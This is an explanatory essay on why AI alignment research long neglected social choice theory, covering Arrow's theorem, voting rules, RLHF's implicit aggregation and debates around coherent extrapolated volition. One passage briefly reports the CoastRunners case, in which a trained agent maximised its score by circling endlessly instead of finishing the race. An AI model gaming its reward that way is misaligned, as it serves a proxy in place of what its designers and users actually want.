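# Why AI alignment research long ignored social choice theory

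## What social choice theory is and what it has to do with alignment

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. The textbook case is an election, but the same mathematics applies to a jury reaching a verdict or a government ranking tax policies. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. Before about 2014, many researchers working on it called it Friendly AI. Social choice theory is relevant to alignment because people want different things, but alignment researchers hardly used it until about 2016.

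The theory goes back at least to the 1780s, when two Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, defended rival ways of counting votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces forms of both methods back to medieval writers. The modern field dates from 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a good voting method ought to meet and asked which methods, if any, met them all, rather than examining methods one at a time.

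### Many rankings in, one ranking out

In the basic setup, each person in a fixed group ranks a fixed set of options from best to worst. The list of everyone's rankings is called a preference profile. An aggregation rule takes a preference profile and returns a collective ranking or choice. If $R_i$ is person $i$'s ranking, a rule that returns a ranking is a function $F$ with $F(R_1, \dots, R_n) = R$, where $R$ is the group's ranking.

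Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is "do whatever person 7 wants". The definition covers only which inputs lead to which outputs, so a group or a machine can have an aggregation rule that nobody wrote down.

Rankings are ordinal, which means they record which option a person prefers but not by how much. Cardinal preferences also record the size of the gap. Interpersonal comparison is a further step, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Cardinal preferences alone don't allow this comparison, because someone can know exactly how strong their own preferences are, on their own scale, without anybody knowing how that scale lines up with a neighbour's.

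Condorcet found that trouble starts with ordinal preferences and only three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. These majority preferences form a cycle and so can't rank the options, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

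A chairman who knows this can get any of the three outcomes by choosing the order of the votes. If the group votes on A against B first and then puts the winner up against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

How often such cycles occur in real life depends on how voters' preferences are distributed. If every possible combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and options grew. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

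### Arrow's theorem, and what it leaves standing

One bad case for one rule proves little about other rules, but Arrow's theorem limits how far the search for a better rule can go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their now-standard form.

The rule must return an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings (universal domain). The answer must be a ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles (ordering). If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree (the weak Pareto principle). The group's order of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two against each other, not on where they place a third (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Finally, no one person's strict preferences may become the group's regardless of what everyone else prefers (non-dictatorship).

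Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting meets four of them but fails the ordering condition, as in the example of the three voters above.

The theorem shows that no rule can use only rankings as input, produce a full ranking, and satisfy every condition on the list. Dropping any one of these requirements or conditions makes some rules possible, although some of them are useless. Some political scientists have read the theorem as a proof that "the will of the people" is an illusion, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from such a specific result.

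Dropping the Pareto principle, for instance, allows a rule that returns the same ranking whatever people prefer. Loosening the ordering condition, so that the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, still leaves only rules that give each member of some set of people a veto.

Restricting the profiles is more promising. Suppose the options are tax rates, and each voter has a favourite rate and likes the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then never cycles, and that with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite wins. But somebody must know in advance that preferences have this shape. That may be a reasonable assumption for tax rates, but it is hard to believe for everything a person might ask of a general-purpose AI system.

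The remaining condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude from the work that followed Arrow that anyone who uses only rankings and wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes has to weaken it. Nearly all familiar voting methods for three or more options already do so.

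### The Borda rule

The best-known rule of this kind is the Borda count. It ranks options by how often voters prefer each one to the others. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and an option's score is its total across all ballots.

Suppose three voters rank four options. One ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. An option scores one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, so with three rivals and three ballots it can score at most 9. A scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and B scores 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so B comes first.

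Now let the first voter move B to the bottom and submit A, C, D, B. B drops to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 points, A still has 7, and A comes first. No voter has changed their mind about A against B. The group's order of A and B flipped because of where one ballot put C and D, which is exactly what independence forbids. (The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives last place one point instead of none; the totals rise by three and the result stays the same.)

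It also shows that the first voter, who wanted A, can get it by lying. When critics raised this, Borda reportedly answered indignantly that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Other rules have this weakness too. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule always names a single winner, accepts every profile and can elect at least three different options, it either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

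So there are many rules, each with a known defect. The practical question is whether it matters which one a group uses, and Conitzer and colleagues have an example with 23 voters in which it matters as much as it possibly could:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. C is eliminated first, with 6 first places against 8 for A and 9 for B. Four of its six ballots then go to A, which beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head votes, which form a cycle here. It discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's single-vote lead over B, so B wins.

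The same 23 people, with the same opinions, have elected each of the three candidates under a different voting rule. This is arguably a more useful fact for alignment than Arrow's theorem, because it shows that the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Designers can easily dismiss an impossibility result on the grounds that no rule is perfect and they have to use one.

### Adding up strength of preference

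Everything above assumes that the rule receives only rankings. The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to give the rule more information, and then the difference between cardinal preferences and interpersonal comparison matters.

Suppose two people face options X and Y. The first rates X at 1 and Y at 0, and the second rates X at 0 and Y at 3. If we add the ratings, Y wins by 3 to 1. But if nothing ties the two scales together, the first person's ratings could be multiplied by ten and still describe the same preferences, and X would then win by 10 to 3. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when preferences are cardinal but can't be compared between people.

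The impossibility goes away if welfare can be compared between people. If it makes sense to compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss, a rule can rank options by the sum of everyone's welfare, as utilitarians recommend and as the economist John Harsanyi argued from expected utility theory. If it makes sense to compare how well off two people are, a rule can rank options by the welfare of whoever is worst off. Both rules satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for input that includes these comparisons.

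Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Many later theorists found that too strict, at least for someone judging policies rather than counting ballots. A planner comparing two health policies may have decent evidence about who gains more, while an election official can't easily find out how much a voter cares. It's not obvious whether an AI developer is more like the planner or the official, and the answer probably depends on the product.

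### Where alignment comes in

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. Two other terms come up constantly. A principal is a person or group whose wishes an AI system ought to serve. A reward function assigns each outcome a single number, which a reinforcement learning system learns to maximise.

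Much can go wrong even with one principal and one reward function. Gabriel describes an artificial agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly instead of finishing the course. The designers agreed that the boat should win the race, but the score they gave it measured something slightly different. Much alignment research is about failures like this, which social choice theory does not help with.

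Serving a second person raises a different problem. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from several people's preferences, mentions an AI assistant that helps a family plan a holiday. The assistant might obey whoever is paying, take a vote, look for a destination that nobody hates, or let the most frequent user prevail because it has seen more of that person's messages. Each of these is an aggregation rule. The last kind can arise by accident when designers build a system for "the user" and several people use it. Any AI that serves more than one person will have some rule for handling their disagreements, even if nobody has stated it.

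*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case with more at stake. A company runs a chatbot that advises high school students on getting into college. It improves the chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Most of the company's customers come from high-income families, and when asked, most prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. So the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but means that some low-income students no longer learn how they could afford college.

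Nobody at this imaginary company decided that a small benefit to many should outweigh a large loss to a few. The comparisons were ordinal, so they recorded that most customers preferred something else, but not how much the others needed what they were about to lose. The training then combined the answers by a rule that nobody had picked. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this is the Borda rule.

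### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Social choice theory does not answer the normative half of alignment. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers proposals to have an AI act on the combined ethical views of society and finds that they involve three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

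Baum's running example is a self-driving car. Its passengers benefit when it drives fast, but nearly everyone else is better off if it drives economically. If the car learns how to drive from its passengers, the people who live with its pollution have no standing. Other cases are harder to settle. Elections exclude children under 15, who make up about a quarter of all living people. Future generations could outnumber everyone now alive many times over.

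Measuring people's values is no easier, because the result can depend on the method. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that watches how she drives will learn to speed, while one that asks her how people ought to drive will learn to save energy, and either could be taken as her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future. The estimates ran from minus 6% to infinity, and much of that spread seems to come from how people were asked.

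He illustrates aggregation with Condorcet's cycle and with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and that learned from the people who talked to it. Users could in effect vote as often as they liked, so a small number who talked to Tay a great deal were able to teach it obscenities.

Baum says designers can't leave all three decisions to an AI, however clever, because the decisions concern how the AI would work out the answer. For example, a system that polls humanity on who should have standing must already have a list of people to poll. Similarly, the men who first voted to enfranchise women could do so only because they already had the vote.

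Of the three, social choice theorists have traditionally worked on aggregation, while writers on AI ethics have, by Baum's account, worked mainly on measurement. Standing falls largely outside the theory. Arrow's theorem takes the voters and the options as given, so it holds whether or not the voters include children. The theory also leaves open what the options should be, a question Baum's list omits. In an election, the options are the names on the ballot. For a language model, Conitzer and colleagues point out, they might be a handful of candidate answers to one question, every possible answer, or every possible setting of the model's internal parameters, and a person could sensibly rank only the first of these.

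A researcher can write at length about whose values an AI should serve (a question of standing) or how to infer what people want from what they do (a question of measurement) without needing a theorem from social choice theory. Alignment research could therefore consider many people's values and still neglect the rules for combining them.

By 2026, papers routinely introduced the subject through this connection. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent work, starts from the point that when the people judging a model's answers really disagree, fitting one reward to their judgments means aggregating them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) opens with the same observation. Most of the mathematics these papers use was published before anyone worried about aligning an AI.

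Alignment researchers made little use of social choice theory before about 2016. One common explanation is that they pictured an AI with a single principal, so there were no disagreements between people to resolve. Another is that machine learning gave them a single reward function, which removed conflicts between people from the problem before anyone could study them. A third is that specialists in computational social choice, the branch shared with computer science that studies algorithms for voting, fair division and related problems, were busy with elections and resource allocation.

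## How often social choice theory appeared in alignment writing before 2016

The most direct evidence that alignment research neglected social choice theory is a footnote in Baum's paper on standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum searched Google Scholar by keyword for discussions of social choice in two bodies of writing about machine ethics. He found one, in a 2010 paper by Nick Tarleton, and noted that it was brief.

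### What Baum searched

One of the two literatures concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humans would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. The other concerns bottom-up machine ethics, which Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and others developed from 2000 onwards. A bottom-up designer builds a machine that learns ethics from its surroundings and from other agents, roughly as children do, whereas a top-down designer picks an ethical theory and programs it in. In some bottom-up versions, the machine learns to imitate people who behave well.

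In 1982, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine of this sort. It would receive many examples of behaviour "that other people called ethical", plus examples of ethical discussion, and work out one or more general theories from them. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on Friendly AI, quoted the passage. If half the people supplying examples approve of white lies and half don't, the machine needs some way of deciding what to learn, and any way of doing so is an aggregation rule.

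Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reject this approach for a different reason. They worry that the machine would learn the wrong lesson from its examples. They retell an old story about an army's neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The objection is good, but it would apply equally if all the examples came from one person.

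Baum thought it remarkable that neither literature had discussed social choice at length, since both proposals combine many people's ethical views into one.

His footnote doesn't give the keywords or the date of the searches. The missing date matters little, since the journal accepted the paper in September 2017 and a late search would still have found earlier work. A bigger limitation is that the footnote covers only CEV and bottom-up ethics. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024) lists "human compatibility" and "value alignment" alongside those two as approaches that match an AI to society's aggregate values, so the footnote can't by itself show what the rest of the alignment field was doing.

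### The one exception

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents CEV as an alternative to programming any particular moral theory into a machine, and describes which parts of the proposal remain underspecified. His suggestion about aggregation is a variant that he calls "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". It has two stages. First, the system works out what each person would want after correcting their factual mistakes and reflecting. Once it has finished doing that for everybody, the extrapolated people "negotiate a combined utility function" for the superintelligence. (A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes.)

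Tarleton does face the problem. He doesn't assume that well-informed people will agree, and he explicitly includes a step where they negotiate their differences. But negotiation covers many possible aggregation rules, and its outcome depends on the terms.

Suppose two people are dividing 100 units of something they both want. If each gets nothing when talks fail, splitting the gains evenly gives them 50 each. If one of them would keep 40 units even without a deal, there are only 60 to gain, and splitting those evenly gives that person 70 and the other 30. The division changes with the fallback, even though both people want the same things as before.

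A negotiation among all of humanity would need terms specifying what happens if no deal is reached, whether one person can block a deal, and whether a majority can make a deal without the rest. Tarleton's description of the variant identifies where an aggregation rule is needed, which is more than most writers of the time did, but it doesn't supply the rule or specify these terms.

The main documents of the period neglect the theory in different ways. Some authors never asked how to combine different people's preferences. Others asked and improvised an answer, and a few knew Arrow's theorem and decided that it didn't apply. These omissions need different explanations, and they may not be failings.

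### Not facing the problem

A year before his paper on CEV, Tarleton co-wrote a short conference paper in which the problem doesn't come up. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argue that people working on machine ethics were relying on assumptions that would fail for a very capable AI. Designers assumed, for instance, that humans would stay more powerful than their machines, that a machine could be tested in conditions like those it would be used in, and that there would be time to correct mistakes.

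Without those assumptions, the three authors conclude, a machine needs explicit goals that "fully reflect those of humanity". The complication they mention is that people have poor insight into what causes their own moral intuitions, which in Baum's terms is a problem of measurement. They treat "humanity" as if it were one person with one set of values to find and copy accurately. This leaves out cases like Condorcet's three voters, where a machine could read all three rankings without error and still find no majority ranking to copy.

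It would be unfair to draw strong conclusions from a paper this short. Muehlhauser and Helm cite another paper from that year in which the same three authors raise worries about machines designed to produce good consequences, so the three had evidently thought further about the subject.

MIRI's 2014 research agenda is better evidence, because an agenda is a statement of priorities. MIRI announced it on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divides the technical work into highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant designs and value learning. The first part takes up about six pages, and value learning about one. The section on highly reliable agent designs covers how an AI should model the world it is part of, make decisions, and reason about mathematical claims it hasn't yet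 proved, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself.

A later version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, renames the part on values "Value Specification" and gives it about twice the space. Neither version has a technical section on combining the preferences of several people. The section headings don't rule out a passing mention, but they show which problems the authors thought deserved a section.

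All the topics under reliable agent designs would remain even if only one person existed. A researcher who believed that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue any goal could reasonably start there. The agenda's closing discussion also has a heading about choosing topics that are "Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". Social choice theory was a large academic field with its own journals, so it may have seemed too crowded, though this is a guess about motives.

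The division MIRI made in 2014 carried over into work on machine learning. Taylor et al. (2016) organise eight research areas around value specification, which aims to give a system the right objective, and error tolerance, which aims to limit the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. They remark that reducing the risk of catastrophe from fallible programmers is itself a shared human value.

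If they are right about that, social choice theory has little to add on this point. When everybody prefers one outcome to another, every rule that satisfies the weak Pareto principle, including the Borda rule and ranked pairs, ranks the two the same way. Someone mainly concerned with preventing a disaster that nobody wants can therefore leave aggregation alone for quite a while. The theory becomes relevant once the disaster has been avoided and people disagree about what to do next.

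### Facing the problem without the theory

By 2010 some writers on Friendly AI had listed aggregation as a requirement. Roko Mijic, for example, drew up five properties that a superintelligence ought to have. One was "preference aggregation", which he described as meaning that the preferences of a whole group "are to be combined somehow". This description left open how to combine them, which is more or less the entire subject of social choice theory.

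The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took up Mijic's list and tried to be more specific. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) proposes that an AI should summarise what people currently want and believe, without guessing what they would want if they were wiser. Goertzel calls a person's combined goals and beliefs a "gobs". The AI searches for a gobs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and on average similar to those that people actually hold.

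The last criterion is an aggregation rule, and Goertzel noticed that it isn't fully defined. He suggested a "$p$'th-power average" as one option and left $p$ open. If $s_i$ is the similarity between a candidate gobs and person $i$'s own, and there are $n$ people, this average is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose there are three people and two candidates. The first candidate has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so it suits two people very well and the third hardly at all. The second has a similarity of 0.6 with everyone. With $p = 1$, the ordinary average, the first candidate wins by 0.63 to 0.60. With $p = -1$, the first candidate's score falls to about 0.25, while the second's stays at 0.60 and wins.

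The value of $p$ sets how much weight the AI gives to people who are badly served. At $p = 1$ the AI maximises only the total, as a utilitarian would. As $p$ falls further below zero, the AI comes closer to considering only whoever is worst off. Economists and philosophers had debated those two rules for decades. Goertzel listed the choice among his "free parameters", alongside the choice of optimisation algorithm.

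Goertzel raised several of social choice theory's main questions in his post without referring to the theory. He wrote that different groups would argue for different parameter values, considered this "a feature not a bug", and suspected that CEV would have the same property if anyone wrote it down as precisely. He also asked whether the search should aim for a Pareto optimum. A reader, Ed Porter, commented that a desire that matters a lot to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker, opposing desire of the majority, which is a problem of cardinal preferences and interpersonal comparison.

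Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 chapter is more scholarly and comes closer to citing the relevant work. They test moral theories by asking what an unstoppable machine would do if programmed to follow each one. A machine told to satisfy human desires would face conflicts, because satisfying one person can mean thwarting another. They suggest it might resolve these conflicts by rewiring everybody to want something compatible, such as lying on the ground.

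They then mention, in a single sentence, two further difficulties for machines that aim at good consequences. One is interpersonal comparison of utility, for which they cite the economist Ken Binmore. The other is that some methods of "value aggregation" have counterintuitive implications, for which they cite Derek Parfit and Gustaf Arrhenius. Both are philosophers known for their work on population ethics, which asks how to compare worlds with different numbers of people in them. Population ethics is close to social choice theory and has its own impossibility theorems, but it doesn't address what to do when a fixed group of people disagree. The discussion then moves on to machines that follow rules.

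The paper favors extrapolating people's values, partly in the hope that different people's values would then converge to some degree. In its example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither exists, their desires might move closer together. This modest hope may be reasonable for disagreements that rest on mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't apply when two people agree on all the facts and want different things.

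Near the end they list open questions, including whose values to extrapolate and how far those values would converge. The list does not include how to combine the values that don't converge. They also want neuroscientists to find out how the brain encodes values, philosophers and mathematicians to improve the extrapolation, decision theorists to study agents that can modify their own decision-making, and economists to help extract preferences from behaviour and brain activity. They assign nobody to work on combining preferences, although economists had been working on that since 1951.

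Voting came up soon afterwards in an article that Muehlhauser and a co-author with the forum name crazy88 had posted by May 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people interested in Friendly AI. They were worried about disagreement within a single person. Someone's idealised self at 30 might give different advice from their idealised self at 60, and it isn't obvious which one an AI should listen to. They recognised this as the problem of interpersonal comparison, arising within one person.

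Their answer borrows an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person and appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another to combine their views into one. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that Bostrom's parliament was appealing because it offered an "effective-sounding procedure", roughly one that a computer could carry out or approximate.

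The parliamentary model sounds more effective than it is. A programmer can't implement "they vote" without knowing the voting rule and who sets the order of the votes, since either can decide the outcome. If members can trade votes, somebody has to choose rules for that too. crazy88 and Muehlhauser say that the model needs more detail, and they worry that a randomly chosen parliament might contain too many members who had gone mad, but they don't discuss the voting rule.

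### Knowing the theory and setting it aside

Muehlhauser already knew about Arrow's theorem, because he had written about it in September 2011. In a forum post under the name lukeprog (2011), *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagines that an AI has extrapolated everybody's values and that people's beliefs have converged but their preferences haven't. He wants the AI's final utility function to satisfy four conditions. Three are Arrow's (non-dictatorship, the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives), and the fourth is that the AI should always make the same decision when it faces the same choices.

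He then argues that Arrow's result is a problem for CEV only if preferences are ordinal, and that recent neuroscience had shown them to be cardinal. The brain, he says, encodes how much a person values an option in the firing rates of particular neurons, so preferences have a natural unit, "action potentials per second".

The argument is missing a step, because escaping Sen's version of the theorem also requires a way to compare preferences between people. Firing rates are measured in the same unit, spikes per second, in everybody's brain. But if we used them to compare preferences, a person whose neurons happened to fire twice as fast would count twice as much, and it's hard to see why they should.

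Readers spotted this quickly. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, replied that combining cardinal preferences was still an open problem, because infinitely many utility functions fit each person's preferences equally well and there is no obvious way to put different people's functions on a common scale. He thought it would be "morally indefensible" for an AI to use whatever scale a brain happens to use internally. Another reader pointed out that someone able to modify their own mind could multiply their utility function by 100, which would leave their own decisions unchanged but give them a hundred times as much influence on the group's.

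lukeprog answered that he didn't know how to solve Dai's problem and that it was beyond the scope of his post. This was an honest reply. It also meant that the post had disposed of Arrow's theorem and left the harder question where it was.

A third reader, Kaj Sotala, urged him to write up the claim for a peer-reviewed journal so that economists could examine it. The published chapter with Helm includes the neuroscience, but uses it to suggest how researchers might recover one person's utility function from inconsistent choices. Those passages don't use Arrow's theorem.

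The anonymous *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (March 2013) tried to revive the objection. It cited a 1977 paper in which the economists Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extended Arrow's result to cardinal preferences. Their version adds a continuity condition, which says roughly that a tiny change in people's preferences shouldn't make the group's preferences jump. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* suggested that this result might turn out to be one of the strongest objections to CEV.

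The commenters were not persuaded, and their reasons were better than those in the 2011 post. They noted that Kalai and Schmeidler, like Sen, assume that each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that adds up utilities on scales somebody has already fixed. One also doubted that Kalai and Schmeidler had chosen the right definition of continuity. The most popular comment recommended Harsanyi's theorem as more relevant, and another forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argued for it at length. The commenters had read at least the part of the literature that came up, and thought they had grounds for not pursuing it further.

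### Whether "ignored" is the right word

Google Scholar mostly indexes papers and books, so Baum's searches would have missed nearly all of this. A search for "social choice" would also have missed discussions that used other terms, such as Tarleton's negotiation, Mijic's "preference aggregation", Goertzel's averages or a parliament of simulated selves, unless the text also included that phrase.

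Sometimes forum writers worked out parts of the theory for themselves. In the comments on the post *CEV-inspired models*, people argue about whether anyone would gain by lying to an AI about their preferences. One suggests that two people could each name a favourite outcome and "go 50-50 between them", so that neither has a reason to lie. Another replies that he seems to have a reason to lie in that case.

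They could both be right, depending on what "50-50" means. Suppose the two favourites are 40 and 60 on some scale. If the AI takes the average, honest answers give 50, but the second person can get 60 by claiming to want 80. If the AI tosses a coin and carries out the winner's choice, exaggerating gains nothing, because the winner gets whatever they named. Such strategic misreporting had been a standard topic in social choice theory since Gibbard and Satterthwaite's work in the 1970s.

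At least some of the people who cared most about CEV knew Arrow's theorem by 2011 and could argue competently about its assumptions, so "ignored" is too strong a word for the people involved. It is much closer to the truth for the published research. The forum discussions didn't lead to a section in MIRI's agenda, and the 2012 chapter spent half a sentence on aggregation, although its lead author had explained Arrow's theorem to others a year earlier.

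This makes ignorance of social choice theory a poor explanation for its neglect, at least in the circle around MIRI. Ignorance may better explain the neglect in bottom-up machine ethics, where Baum's searches didn't find even a brief discussion of the theory.

### How neglected, compared with what

One researcher has tried to put numbers on the neglect. In an overview written around 2020, Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research by how much they might help to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and by how neglected each was in 2015 and 2020 and would probably be in 2030. A score of 10 means most neglected. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the areas are enough to show where social choice stood:

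| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Agent foundations is the theory of what agents are and how they should make decisions, and it includes much of MIRI's agenda. Preference learning is research on inferring what people want in a form a machine can act on.

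These numbers need to be read with caution because Critch was arguing for more work on computational social choice, which he rated 7 out of 10 for helpfulness, against 1 for preference learning. They also don't measure what alignment researchers read. He counts preference learning as well attended partly because the advertising industry has always wanted it. He also admits to raising the neglect score of research on human–robot interaction because he wants the whole field of AI to move in that direction.

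Even so, Critch rated social choice as no more neglected in 2015 than fairness, and less neglected than interpretability or MIRI's own speciality. Very few people were working on any of these areas, and a field that small leaves most topics out. Between 2015 and 2020, the neglect score for preference learning fell from 5 to 1 and the score for fairness from 7 to 3, while the score for computational social choice fell only from 7 to 5. Research on learning what people want was advancing faster than research on what to do when people want different things.

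## Did early alignment work assume a single principal?

The simplest explanation for the neglect is that early alignment researchers pictured one person instructing one machine. If so, it was hardly neglect, because social choice theory is about combining the preferences of several people and is little use when there is only one.

The argument assumes that early work had one human in mind and that one human never poses an aggregation problem. The first assumption is doubtful, because the best-known proposal of the period was for an AI that would serve everyone alive.

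### CEV and its six billion principals

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described the programmers of a Friendly AI as "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger vote than anyone else. He wanted the AI to act on the wishes of everyone then alive, roughly six billion people.

Yudkowsky distinguished a person's volition from their decisions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is to get box B. To find somebody's volition on a harder question, the AI would model their mind and work out what they would choose if they knew more, had longer to think and were more like the person they wish they were. It would also model how people influence each other, since nobody forms their opinions alone.

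How far to trust an extrapolated wish depends on its spread, muddle and distance. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. For example, the AI might only be able to predict a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you had it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. It ranges from wishes you would agree with as soon as you heard them to ones you would find incomprehensible.

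Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. They still add something interesting to the usual set-up of social choice theory, in which a ballot counts the same however much thought the voter gave it.

The AI then looks for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong disagreement from others. Coherence rises as more people agree and falls as more people disagree, though muddled opponents count for less. It also rises when supporters have stronger emotions or a "more settled philosophy". Coherence should be easier to counter than to create.

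This is an aggregation rule in outline, and a cardinal one. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a simple one fits the description:

$$C = \sum_{i \in \text{for}} w_i s_i \;-\; k \sum_{j \in \text{against}} w_j s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is how strongly person $i$ feels. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a clear and predictable wish and lower for a muddled or spread-out one. The constant $k$ is greater than 1 if objections count for more than support. The AI acts when $C$ is high enough.

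In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If strengths add up, with every weight and $k$ equal to 1, the minority must care more than six times as much per person to outweigh the majority. That threshold falls to three times if muddle halves the majority's weight, and to one and a half times if objections also count double. The minority's chances therefore depend heavily on constants that nobody had chosen.

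"Six times as much" also presupposes an interpersonal comparison, since someone has to put both groups' feelings on one scale, and the essay gives no method for doing so. Weighting people by emotional intensity has the same flaw as using lukeprog's firing rates, because excitable people would count for more. Weighting them by settled philosophy would favor fanatics, who tend to have one. A fanatic who knew more might become less certain, but then the result depends on how well the extrapolation works, and a fanatic whose beliefs survived it would get extra weight.

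### More agreement to steer than to forbid

Yudkowsky also wanted the required level of agreement to depend on what the AI would do. Steering humanity into a narrow range of futures would take more agreement than ruling such a range out. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He says this is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

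National constitutions often work this way, requiring more support to change things than to leave them alone. Social choice theorists knew a lot about such rules. In Condorcet's example with three voters, each majority in the cycle is two out of three. An AI that acted only on majorities larger than two thirds would do nothing in this case, so it would never enter the cycle.

The same method works with more options, but it requires a larger majority. With $m$ options, a rule that requires the agreement of more than $(m-1)/m$ of the voters can't produce a cycle. For ten options, that means more than 90%. If there were a cycle through all ten, each step would have fewer than 10% of voters against it. The dissenters from all ten steps would together make up less than 100% of voters, so at least one voter would agree with every step. That voter's own preferences would then form a cycle, which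 contradicts the theory's assumption that each voter has a consistent ranking.

Economists had worked this out in the 1970s. With a thousand options the threshold is 99.9%, and a superintelligence choosing among possible futures would have far more than a thousand. So anyone who wants this guarantee from head counts alone has to require near-unanimity, and unanimity tends to favor whoever likes things as they are. Yudkowsky may have been willing to accept that. He says that an AI that finds too much chaos in people's wishes should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

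This caution suggests a defence of the single-principal explanation. If CEV acts only where people's wishes agree, then humanity is in effect one principal whenever the AI acts, with no disagreements left to resolve. Nick Bostrom, who tentatively favoured CEV in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, relied on the same feature. He stressed that CEV "is only supposed to act when our wishes cohere" and that it did not require blending every way of life into one.

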